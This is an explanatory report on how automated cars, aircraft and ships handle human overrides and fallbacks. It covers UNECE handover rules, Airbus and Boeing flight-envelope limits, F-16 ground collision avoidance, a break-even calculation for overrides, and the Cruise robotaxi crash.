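# Human override and fallback modes in automated vehicles, aircraft and ships

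## What human override and fallback are for

Cars, aircraft and ships can now do much of their own steering, and sometimes all of it, so their designers have to plan for overrides and fallbacks. An override is a human action that fully or partly overrules or stops an automated system. A fallback is what happens when the automation, or the person who should take over from it, can no longer continue safely. The two are easy to confuse because they often work through the same pedals and steering wheel.

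A car might be driving itself along a German motorway at 95 km/h, with the driver watching a film on the dashboard screen, when roadworks begin and the lane markings disappear. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for automated lane keeping, sets out what must happen next. On detecting the problem, the system issues a handover request, a signal for the driver to take control. The request consists of a light plus a sound or vibration. The film stops, but the car keeps driving. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still does nothing, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², stopping on the hard shoulder if it can get there and otherwise in its own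 lane. The system then switches off, and the car stays there until a person drives it away.

At 95 km/h a car covers about 26 metres per second. If it holds that speed during the ten-second wait, it travels about 260 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 87 metres and nearly seven seconds, so the whole sequence lasts at least about 17 seconds, unless a severe failure lets the system skip the wait and start the manoeuvre at once.

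Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), a press release on the company's Drive Pilot system, describes the same automatic stop when a driver ignores increasingly urgent prompts, perhaps because of a medical emergency. New cars that let the driver look away have become rare. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both retreated because of high cost and weak demand, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), and the 2026 S-Class arrived without Drive Pilot, as Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports. A successor for speeds up to 130 km/h is in development, with no release date. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) also provides for an automatic stop in cars whose drivers must watch the road the whole time, in case a driver stops responding to warnings.

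The motorway example involved only a fallback. The automation reached its limit, the driver failed to step in, and the system stopped the car. It would have been an override if, for example, the driver had thought the car was too close to a lorry and steered away while all the system's self-checks still reported normal operation. The difference matters for design because a fallback can start only when the system detects trouble in itself, on the road or in the driver, while an override covers trouble the system misses.

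A driver who takes the wheel because the car requested it is doing something between an override and a fallback. This report counts it as part of the fallback, even though the physical action is the same as in an override. UNECE's Regulation 157 also treats the two cases differently. An attentive driver can switch the system off during a handover request just by taking hold of the wheel, but at other times has to steer against the system with a certain force for a certain time. A person can also override a fallback. Volvo Cars' *Emergency stop assist*, a manual page for a function that stops the car when the driver seems unresponsive, says that drivers can cancel the stop by steering, braking or accelerating.

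### The jobs of an override

People want overrides for at least four reasons, and a control that serves one of them well can be nearly useless for another.

The everyday use of override is to correct a wrong action. The automation is basically working but has picked a bad gap or speed, and the person wants to change only that, immediately. They need a graded control within reach of their hands and feet. Whether the automation should continue afterwards is a separate choice. UNECE's Regulation 171, for cars with a supervising driver, describes an override as a temporary intervention in the assistance. Under Regulation 157, a driver who overrides the steering while holding the wheel normally ends the automated driving. The stricter rule makes sense for a driver who had not been watching the road, because a sudden switch to partly automated driving is confusing.

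A person may also need to stop a runaway function, which is one that keeps acting when it should have stopped. Examples are an electric motor that goes on trimming an aircraft nose-down and a speed controller that holds the throttle open. The fault may lie in the same software that would have to process and carry out the person's command, so the person needs a way to cut the function off without relying on that software. The control can be crude, but it has to work, and the person has to know which switch cuts off which function.

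Human override and fallback are also for situations that the designers did not foresee. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to bring itself to a stop, and one of their categories covers causes that the design did not take into account. These include events that nobody imagined or that engineers dismissed as too improbable, familiar hazards that exceed the values used in the design, and passengers behaving badly. A cut-out switch does little for any of these, because somebody has to work out what is going on and find another way through, which takes information, time and close to a full set of controls. Kröger and Brettin also looked at remote operators who must decide what to do with a stranded car, and they expect mistakes to be fairly likely, though less so with experience. Their conclusion comes from an analysis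 of the task and not an experiment, but it is a good reason not to treat "a human will handle it" as a finished design.

The last purpose of human override is to keep someone responsible. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces this idea to the debate over autonomous weapons, where one proposal gave the human several roles, including fail-safe and the person who answers for the outcome. Two conditions come up repeatedly in that literature. The system's behaviour should follow human reasons and intentions ("tracking"), and at least one human should both be able to exert control and bear moral responsibility for what the system does ("tracing"). Both parts of tracing matter, because an override that a person has no time or information to use leaves that person to blame without giving them control. Keeping someone responsible therefore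 also requires a clear display of whether the human or the system is driving, and a record of it afterwards. Regulation 157 requires such a recorder.

Designers can also split the jobs up. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, allows for an on-board operator who may tell the system to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive, and so cannot correct the steering. After the stop, the operator can ask the system to drive the vehicle to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. This limited control may well be enough for a slow shuttle.

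### Levels, operating conditions and the safe state

The importance of the override depends on what the person is doing while the automation is running. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it helps with both, but the driver supervises and stays responsible. From here on, "driver assistance system" means a level 2 system. An automated driving system, level 3 and above, performs the whole driving task within its limits. At level 3, it still relies on a fallback user, a person who need not watch the road but must take over when asked. At level 4, it needs no fallback user within its limits, and at level 5, it has no special limits on where and when it can drive.

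The main change in the human's fallback role comes between level 2 and level 3. A level 2 driver is supposed to watch for errors and correct them all the time, while a level 3 user does not have to notice anything until the handover request comes. S&P Global places liability on the manufacturer from level 3 upwards, and sees this as a main reason why carmakers prefer to sell level 2. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported the approval in June 2026 of the first global rules for automated driving systems. These rules replace the numbered levels with a simpler division between features that need a fallback user and features that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

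The "limits" in these definitions are the operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as road type, weather, speed or time of day. The domain can be narrow. According to Auto.cz, the American version of Drive Pilot worked only on approved motorways, in good weather, by daylight and up to 40 mph. Leaving the domain is one of the standard triggers for a fallback. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes two fallbacks, a handover to a human safety driver and a minimal risk manoeuvre. A fault inside the domain, such as a failed sensor, can trigger either one.

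A fallback aims for a safe state. For automated road vehicles, this is usually called a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin point out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at that moment. It can still be dangerous, for example when a car is standing in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The UN drafters have moved to more modest wording. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks their papers, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in parts of the draft rules with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

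### Why a car, an aircraft and a ship need different answers

Unlike an aircraft or a ship, a car can usually stop within seconds and then stay where it is without using its engine or computers. The remaining danger comes mostly from other traffic. Much of road-vehicle fallback therefore consists of braking well and choosing where to stop.

An aircraft has to keep flying, under control, until it lands, and over an ocean the nearest runway can be hours away. If all its engines fail, an airliner at cruising height can still glide for twenty minutes or more, and somebody has to fly it the whole way down. (A small drone can often just land where it is.) An override on an aircraft should therefore remove only the function that is causing the problem and leave the crew with everything else, and the fallback has to be a simpler way of flying rather than a total shutdown.

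A ship can stop its engines and stay afloat, but it can't stop as easily as a car. A large ship keeps moving for a long way after its engines stop, and it steers worse as it slows. Once it has stopped, wind and current start to move it. An anchor helps only where the water is shallow enough. To hold position in deep water, a ship needs thrusters, electrical power and a reliable position fix, which may be what has just failed. The crew may have plenty of time to sort this out in open sea but hardly any in a narrow channel.

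The people expected to take over also differ in training and alertness. The fallback user in a car is typically alone, has no special training and may be half asleep. An airliner has two pilots who practise failures in simulators, and a ship usually has a qualified officer on watch. A large red button that cuts all drive power can be a sensible override on a shuttle bus at walking pace, but it would be a hazard on an airliner.

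### Hard-wired and intuitive

Designers and regulators often want an override to be both "hard-wired" and "intuitive". These are separate properties, and a control can have either without the other. A hard-wired override acts through a dedicated circuit or a mechanical link, not through the software that it overrules. An intuitive override responds to what a person would do anyway, such as braking or turning the wheel.

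| | Intuitive | Not intuitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-wired | Brake pedal with a hydraulic link to the brakes | Guarded cut-out switch |
| Not hard-wired | Steering force that software reads | Touchscreen menu |

The brake pedal has both properties. A frightened driver stamps on it without thinking, and the fluid carries the pressure to the wheels whatever the computer is doing. Without the hydraulic link, as in a car whose pedal only sends an electronic signal, the pedal belongs in the lower row, though the driver would feel no difference until something failed.

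A guarded cut-out switch, which sits under a protective cover, physically opens the circuit that powers a function. It works even when the software has failed badly, which makes it the natural choice for stopping a runaway. But using it isn't instinctive. The operator has to recognise the fault, remember the switch and find it. Lifting the cover, which prevents accidental use, takes a little more time.

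Drivers turn the wheel by reflex, but in an automated car software often determines whether the turn counts as an override. UNECE's Regulation 157 requires a threshold of force and duration so that a knee resting against the wheel does not trigger an override, and the threshold varies with whether the driver seems attentive. This filter is reasonable, but a fault in it can defeat the override. A touchscreen menu is a poor place for urgent controls because it needs working software, a free hand and several seconds of looking away from the road, though it may be acceptable for changing a setting before a journey.

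A layered fallback consists of several fallbacks in a fixed order, each taking over when the one before it fails. "Layered" often appears beside the other two terms, but it is not in the table because it describes a whole arrangement rather than a single control. The motorway example had two layers, the driver and then the automatic stop. Mercedes-Benz duplicated Drive Pilot's electrics, steering and brakes so that one broken part would not prevent the automatic stop. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail separately, and a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several of them, can defeat the whole arrangement. UNECE's Regulation 157 allows for a similar situation, in which a severe failure may leave the system unable to meet the regulation's requirements. The system must then still aim for a safe handover to the driver, who may have been watching a film just before.

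## Deciding when the human may overrule the machine

Designers must decide in advance whose command prevails when a person and an automated system command different things. They can decide this separately for each function. An airline pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time, for example, but on an Airbus the pilot normally cannot stall the wing by pulling back on the stick. Broadly, designers can let the human always override the machine, let the human override it within limits, let the machine briefly override the human, or give the occupants no way to intervene.

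Giving the human the final say suits functions where the person knows things the system cannot sense. It also helps because no designer can list every situation in advance. In robot-assisted surgery, Calvert writes, the robot follows the surgeon's hands and the surgeon can override it in real time, so control and responsibility stay with one person. A pilot who always has the final say also does not have to work out during an emergency whether a command will take effect.

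Limits on human control make sense when the danger depends on a physical quantity that a computer can measure better than a person can feel, such as how close a wing is to stalling. A frightened pilot can then pull the stick all the way back and get close to the wing's best climb without having to judge the exact angle. Anti-lock brakes do much the same for a driver who stamps on the pedal.

The argument for letting the machine briefly overrule a person is that the person may react too slowly. Someone who needs two seconds to react cannot prevent a crash that is one second away. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to defend machines that take authority on their own initiative. They think the principle that the human must have final authority is right in some contexts and wrong in others.

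Removing the occupants' controls is easiest to defend when nobody on board can be expected to drive well. A robotaxi may carry a child, a drunk adult or someone asleep. People still control such a vehicle, but less directly. Calvert counts designers, regulators and society among those who exert control over automated cars, and cites an argument from the debate on autonomous weapons that human control does not require a direct link to the machine.

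### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airliners have long used both limits that a pilot cannot exceed and limits that a pilot can override, so the two can be compared. Both depend on fly-by-wire, in which computers process the pilot's commands before they reach the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally intact.

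Airbus introduced its system largely with the A320 in 1988. According to Airbus (2023), the normal mode guards against stalling, flying too fast, pitching too steeply, banking too far, overloading the structure and running out of energy. These are hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed by pulling harder on the stick. Boeing's 777, 787 and 747-8 have soft limits. As the aircraft nears the edge of its flight envelope, the crew get visual and audible warnings and feel a stop in the controls, but Airways Magazine notes that they can push past the stop in an emergency. That fits Boeing's stated philosophy, quoted in Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, that the pilot is the final authority.

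The sharpest argument has been over how much load the pilot may put on the aircraft. An aircraft carries a load of 1 g in level flight, and a hard pull-up multiplies it. Aviation Today (1999) presented the dispute through John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association. Airbus limits the pilot to 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50% safety margin and should survive about 3.8 g. Rogers wanted access to that margin, arguing that overstressing an aircraft does less damage than hitting a mountain. He proposed a button on the stick that would allow 3 g at the first press and 3.5 g at the second.

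Lauber replied that another half g could turn the beginnings of a stall into a full one, and that there was no data for training pilots to use such a button. Physics partly supports him, because the speed at which a wing stalls rises with the square root of the load. At 2.5 g, it is about 1.6 times the stalling speed in level flight. Below that speed, the wing stalls before the load reaches 2.5 g, so the margin that Rogers wanted from lifting the load limit exists only at higher speeds.

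Both men supported their case with a 1985 accident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew recovered and landed at San Francisco, but the aircraft passed through 5 g and lost large parts of its tail. Those who wanted an override took this as proof that crews sometimes need far more than 2.5 g. Lauber answered that an Airbus A340 would have descended to keep its speed as soon as it began to slow, and so would never have entered the dive. Neither claim can be tested, and the 747SP had no fly-by-wire system of either kind.

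Hard limits protect best against the more common mistake, in which a startled pilot pulls or rolls too far. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, according to Aviation Today, and so has little practice at judging 3 g by feel. With the Airbus system, a pilot facing a hillside just pulls the stick fully back, and the aircraft pitches to the best angle, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. But the pilot cannot use the last part of the aircraft's strength or fly a manoeuvre the designers did not foresee, and depends on protections that can be lost after certain multiple failures. Soft limits let a pilot go beyond them in a situation the designers did not foresee, but they also let a pilot who has misread the situation do so.

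Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. It includes the Boeing 777 and 787 in that generation, and their pilots can override the protection. The figure therefore supports envelope protection in general but doesn't show whether pilots should be able to override it. Other improvements in newer aircraft may also explain part of the fall.

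Several modern aircraft have sticks that are simply sprung, so they feel the same whether or not the computer is cutting back the pilot's command. This weakness of hard limits may be fixable. Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, in *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, designed a system that keeps the hard limits but makes the stick push back near them, so the pilot can feel them approaching.

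### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

A fighter pilot can pass out in a tight turn, and one who is busy or disoriented can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Warnings do little to help an unconscious pilot, so Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls from the pilot for a few seconds.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's account for the US Air Force, describes a prompt to the pilot when a crash looks likely. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

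Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, is designed to intervene late. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and would soon do so if it kept interrupting low flying. To find out how late it should intervene, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and then rated their anxiety. Engineers used the results to measure a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when an automatic recovery stops being annoying and the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. They measured this in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height.

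*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes the same idea. A recovery counts as nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because if a gentler pull would have been enough, the system could have waited longer.

Pilots were adamant about keeping final authority, and an early test team let them override the system completely, but the team changed its mind after testing. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, records test engineer Mark Skoog's account that a 0.3-second override during a recovery could cost hundreds of feet. A jet descending at 900 feet per second covers 270 feet in that time. To keep ordinary stick movements in the wrong direction from spoiling the recovery, the team then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw but allowed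 extra pull, up to the wing's limit. The pilot could still cancel the whole recovery by hitting a paddle switch on the stick or pushing forward with 19 pounds of force, about 85 newtons.

Two incidents over Nevada in 2020 show why a brief machine veto can be worth having. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

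The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither figure is dated, but both are higher than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots that Lockheed Martin gave Popular Science in 2021. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes further upgrades to the F-16 system but gives no new total. In 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported an Israeli contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over an F-16 even if its pilot is unconscious.

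Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust. They also warned that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, expecting it to rescue them. The count of saves would not show this, because it leaves out the close calls that the system encouraged.

### A break-even rule

If all errors do equal harm, three probabilities determine whether an override is worth having. In a given situation, the machine is wrong with probability *m*. If it is wrong, the human corrects it with probability *h*. If it is right, the human overrules it with probability *f*.

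Without an override, the chance of harm is *m*. With one, it is *m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*f*, which adds the machine errors that the human misses to the correct actions that the human spoils. The override helps only if this sum is smaller than *m*, which simplifies to:

*m* × *h* > (1 − *m*) × *f*

If *m* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.7, the machine makes 100 errors in 100,000 situations and the human corrects 70 of them. To reduce the total number of errors, the human must wrongly override fewer than 70 of the 99,900 correct actions, so *f* must stay below about 0.0007. If the machine improves until *m* = 0.00001, it makes one error in 100,000 situations, and *f* must stay below about 0.000007, or one wrongful override in roughly 143,000 correct actions. A person whose overrides made the original machine safer could easily make the improved one more dangerous.

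At the break-even point, exactly half of all overrides are justified. An operator with good records could in principle check what share of its overrides were justified, although it is often hard to establish what would have happened if the person had done nothing. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller version of the calculation for detecting faults, which counts misses and false alarms separately for human and machine and assigns a separate penalty to each kind of mistake.

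Engineers already make a similar comparison when a machine overrules a human. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration of Auto GCAS in light aircraft, proposes a "risk ratio", the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions that it causes, and LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as the reason for counting them. A ratio below one means that the system lowers the overall risk of collision. They would still require the pilot to be able to disconnect it at once, and would allow false activations that create a collision risk no more than once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route.

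The break-even rule needs accurate inputs, and *m* is the hardest to know. Auto GCAS completed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, according to Shapiro. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.2%. Showing that *m* is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to test, where a machine with an excellent average may be wrong one time in ten.

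*h* does not stay fixed as machines improve, either. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator when the operator must still handle abnormal conditions. Someone who sees one error in 100,000 situations gets almost no practice at correcting errors. The human may also be confused in an unfamiliar situation, so a high *m* can come with a low *h*.

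Errors also differ in severity. If an uncorrected machine error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the condition becomes *m* × *h* × *k* > (1 − *m*) × *f*. A wrongful override that stops a shuttle at walking pace annoys the passengers, but one that steers it may cause it to hit a cyclist. The values below are illustrative.

| Case | *m* | *h* | *k* | *f* must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
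| Steering override, fairly reliable machine | 0.001 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Steering override, very reliable machine | 0.00001 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.000007 |
| Stop command, very reliable machine | 0.00001 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.0007 |
| Steering override, unfamiliar situation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 |

A stop command can therefore be worth having on a machine that is far too reliable to justify a steering override, but this depends on where the vehicle stops. An emergency stop in the fast lane of a motorway may be as bad as a swerve, and an aircraft has no stop command. A button that makes a car pull over at the next safe place has a higher *k* than one that makes it brake hard, but is less useful if the car is about to hit something.

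The design of the control also changes the numbers. The F-16 team lowered *f* by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, and kept some of the benefit of *h* with the paddle switch. So the rule is more useful for comparing override designs than for deciding whether to have an override.

### Cars with no controls for the occupants

Zoox and Tesla have both designed robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road-safety regulator, questioned in a July 2026 television interview whether driverless cars should still need manual controls. The European Union had just begun to require a camera that monitors the driver's face. The two policies apply to different cars, because a camera is useful where a driver is responsible and a robotaxi has no driver. Popa nevertheless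 presents them as opposite bets.

The developers argue first that a passenger has no duty to watch the road and may not know how to drive. Such a person would rarely notice a machine error in time, but could still grab the wheel in a fright, by accident or as a joke. If *h* is only 0.05 and *m* is 0.00001, then under the break-even rule there must be fewer than one wrongful grab in two million correct actions. Locking the controls during the journey would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the reason for having them. Developers can add that a car with no driving position has more room for passengers, including people who cannot drive and would gain nothing from a wheel.

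Critics can reply that this calculation assumes what is in dispute, because the developer estimates *m*, mostly from ordinary driving. The estimate leaves out floods and badly marked roadworks, where a person might need a wheel to take over. Critics also worry that if the car stops across a junction and its data link has failed, neither a passenger nor a police officer can drive it away, and that a network fault could strand a whole fleet at once. They also object that, with nobody on board able to act, the law has to place the blame clearly on a company.

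Much of the critics' case supports more limited controls than a steering wheel, such as a button for passengers to request that the car pull over and a way for emergency crews to move it slowly. The on-board operator whom European rules allow on driverless shuttles already has much the same powers.

Private cars are a harder case, because the owner often can drive and may want to go where the automation cannot. A licensed owner whose car has stopped at the edge of a snowstorm has time to look around before taking over, so *h* is high and *f* is low. A wheel that unlocks only when the car is stationary would let the owner take over in this situation without letting a startled passenger steer at 100 km/h.

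## Choosing a safe state and the layers that lead to it

A driver who takes over at the edge of a snowstorm has time to look around only if the car has stopped somewhere safe. Designers have to decide in advance how the automation should rank stopping places and what it should do when it cannot reach the best one. Designers of aircraft and ships face the same problem but have different options.

### Ranking the reachable states

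A simple way to compare safe states is to add the risk of getting to each one to the risk of staying there:

*total risk* = *risk of getting there* + *risk per minute there* × *minutes until someone resolves the situation*

The table applies this sum to a car, using illustrative units of risk and a wait of 30 minutes.

| Situation | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder or at the kerb | Leave the road |
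| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway, one of two power supplies lost | 1 + 10 × 30 = 301 | 5 + 1 × 30 = 35 | 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 23 |
| Motorway, side sensors lost | 1 + 10 × 30 = 301 | 100 + 1 × 30 = 130 | 400 + 0.1 × 30 = 403 |
| Slow city street, side sensors lost | 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 | 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 26 | 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 63 |

A car that has lost only a spare power supply does best to drive on to the next exit. A car that has lost its side sensors should not drive that far, and the shoulder is its least bad choice. On a slow street, a car with the same fault does better to stop where it is. If help could reach the motorway within five minutes, however, the car without side sensors would do better to stay in its lane (51 units) than to cross to the shoulder (105).

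Kröger and Brettin make a similar argument without numbers. They regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. They worry less about a car stopped in its lane in town, where speeds differ less and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. They also say that moving a stranded car can make things worse, because a remote operator may lose the connection halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect an obstacle to start moving.

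The sum above leaves out harm to people who are not near the car. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, analysed publicly documented incidents in which stopped automated vehicles blocked traffic, obstructed emergency services or caused access problems for passengers and pedestrians. Stopping on a city street may be safest for the car itself but still a bad choice if a fire engine needs to get past.

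An airliner's crew can continue, divert to a nearer airport or land at once. Continuing is reasonable when enough spare equipment remains. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes four computers on the A340-600, any one of which can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety targets, and Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could take off with one out of order. But if the crew cannot put out a fire, the risk grows every minute, so even landing on water may be better than flying to an airport an hour away.

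A badly damaged aircraft that still flies well falls somewhere in between. When an engine on a Qantas A380 burst after take-off from Singapore in 2010, the crew stayed in the air to work through their checklists before returning. Airbus test pilot Lelaie notes in *A380*, an account of the aircraft's flight controls, that the crew still had everything they needed to land safely.

A ship's crew can slow down, hold position, anchor or drift. Drifting may be harmless for hours in open sea, but it is the worst option when the wind is blowing the ship towards rocks. In that case, the crew should anchor if they can. Slowing down early in a narrow channel gives the crew more options, because anchors and bow thrusters (propellers near the front that push the ship sideways) are of little use at speed.

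Sometimes every state a car can reach on a road is bad. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the car should then not drive itself there, even if it could handle the driving. A long tunnel with no shoulder might fall outside the car's operational design domain for this reason. Similarly, twin-engined airliners may cross an ocean only on routes that stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport.

### Four layers for a car

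Once designers have ranked the safe states, they need a sequence of fallbacks, each able to reach one of those states with less working equipment than the fallback before it. The table shows one such sequence for a car with a fallback user.

| Layer | Trigger | What still has to work | What it hands to the next layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded operation | Loss of a spare part, or worsening weather | Normal sensing and control, at lower speed | A slower car and a description of the fault |
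| Handover request | An approaching limit of the domain, or a fault that leaves only a short time to drive | The automated driving, the warnings and an awake user | A car still under control, with time left to stop |
| Automatic manoeuvre | No response from the user, or a fault too severe to wait | Steering, brakes and enough sensing to check the stopping place | A planned path and speed to follow if sensing fails |
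| Emergency stop | Loss of sensing or of the main computer | Brakes, a way to hold the steering and stored power | A stationary car that somebody has to move |

Each layer should depend on fewer working systems than the one above it. An emergency stop that relied on the main computer would not work if that computer failed. Each layer also has to start early enough that, if it fails, the next one can still work. The handover and stop on the German motorway took at least 17 seconds, so a backup battery that powered the steering and brakes for ten seconds would run out before the car stopped.

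The last layer is dependable because it does so little, but that also makes it dangerous. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examined an unmanned vehicle for motorway work whose emergency mode, Safe Halt, stops it without sensing its surroundings. In one case, the vehicle drifts sideways into the next lane at 0.4 m/s, which takes it two metres, or more than half a lane, in five seconds. The vehicle might also hit a broken-down car on the shoulder, an obstacle expected about once a week. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end well.

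A layer can also fail because nothing triggers it. Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes of a stop, such as a power failure, with groups of up to eight experts. In most of the cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving outside the traffic rules or its design limits. This led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously.

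### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise later released a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her.

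The woman fell, and most of her body disappeared from the lidar's view (lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. Carrier Management (2024), drawing on the same analysis, reports that the car could have stayed there. But its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over to the kerb. Cruise confirmed that the car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her with it. It reached 7.7 mph (about 12 km/h).

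The car did not need to pull over. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in the car's estimated position. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance, and the review concluded that an attentive human would have known that something had been hit.

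Spare sensors and computers would therefore have helped little. The fallback worked mechanically, but it relied on a wrong account of what had happened. Clearing the lane is sensible after a light knock on the side but very dangerous when someone is under the car. If pulling over removes one unit of risk and moving with a person underneath adds 1,000, the car should move only when the probability that nobody is there exceeds 99.9%. That probability is far lower when the car has just hit a pedestrian and its sensors no longer detect her.

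Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reports that the new software keeps them stationary in similar cases. This makes blocked lanes more likely but reduces the chance of dragging someone.

Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two. This weakens the review as evidence of the company's conduct more than as evidence of the physical sequence, which the car's own cameras recorded. According to Fortune (2024), in early contacts with some regulators Cruise told them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out that it had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October.

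### Airbus control laws after a fault

An airliner cannot make an emergency stop in flight, so Airbus designed a fallback sequence in which the aircraft keeps flying with progressively less help from its computers. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to process the pilot's commands. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* gives the sequence for the A330, which the table summarizes.

| Law | Examples of triggers | What the pilots lose |
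| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | No serious fault | Nothing |
| Alternate 1 | One air data source or one elevator fails | Automatic stall protection and limits on pitch |
| Alternate 2 | Both engines stop, or two air data or two inertial units fail | Also the limit on bank angle, and sometimes other protections |
| Direct | All three primary computers or all three inertial units fail | All protections, the autopilot and automatic trim |
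| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Everything except pitch trim and the rudder |

The order follows from the information each law needs. In normal law, the stick commands a load on the aircraft, and the computers need trustworthy measurements of speed, angle and motion to deliver it safely. In direct law, the surfaces follow the stick, so the computers don't need most of those measurements, and one working flight control computer is enough. In mechanical backup, the pilots try to keep the aircraft level with the trim and rudder pedals while they restart the computers.

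At each step the pilots have to do more themselves. Under alternate law, pulling the stick fully back can stall the aircraft, although a "STALL" warning sounds. The pilots therefore need to know which law is active. Traverse and colleagues write that the aircraft clearly warns them when the law changes.

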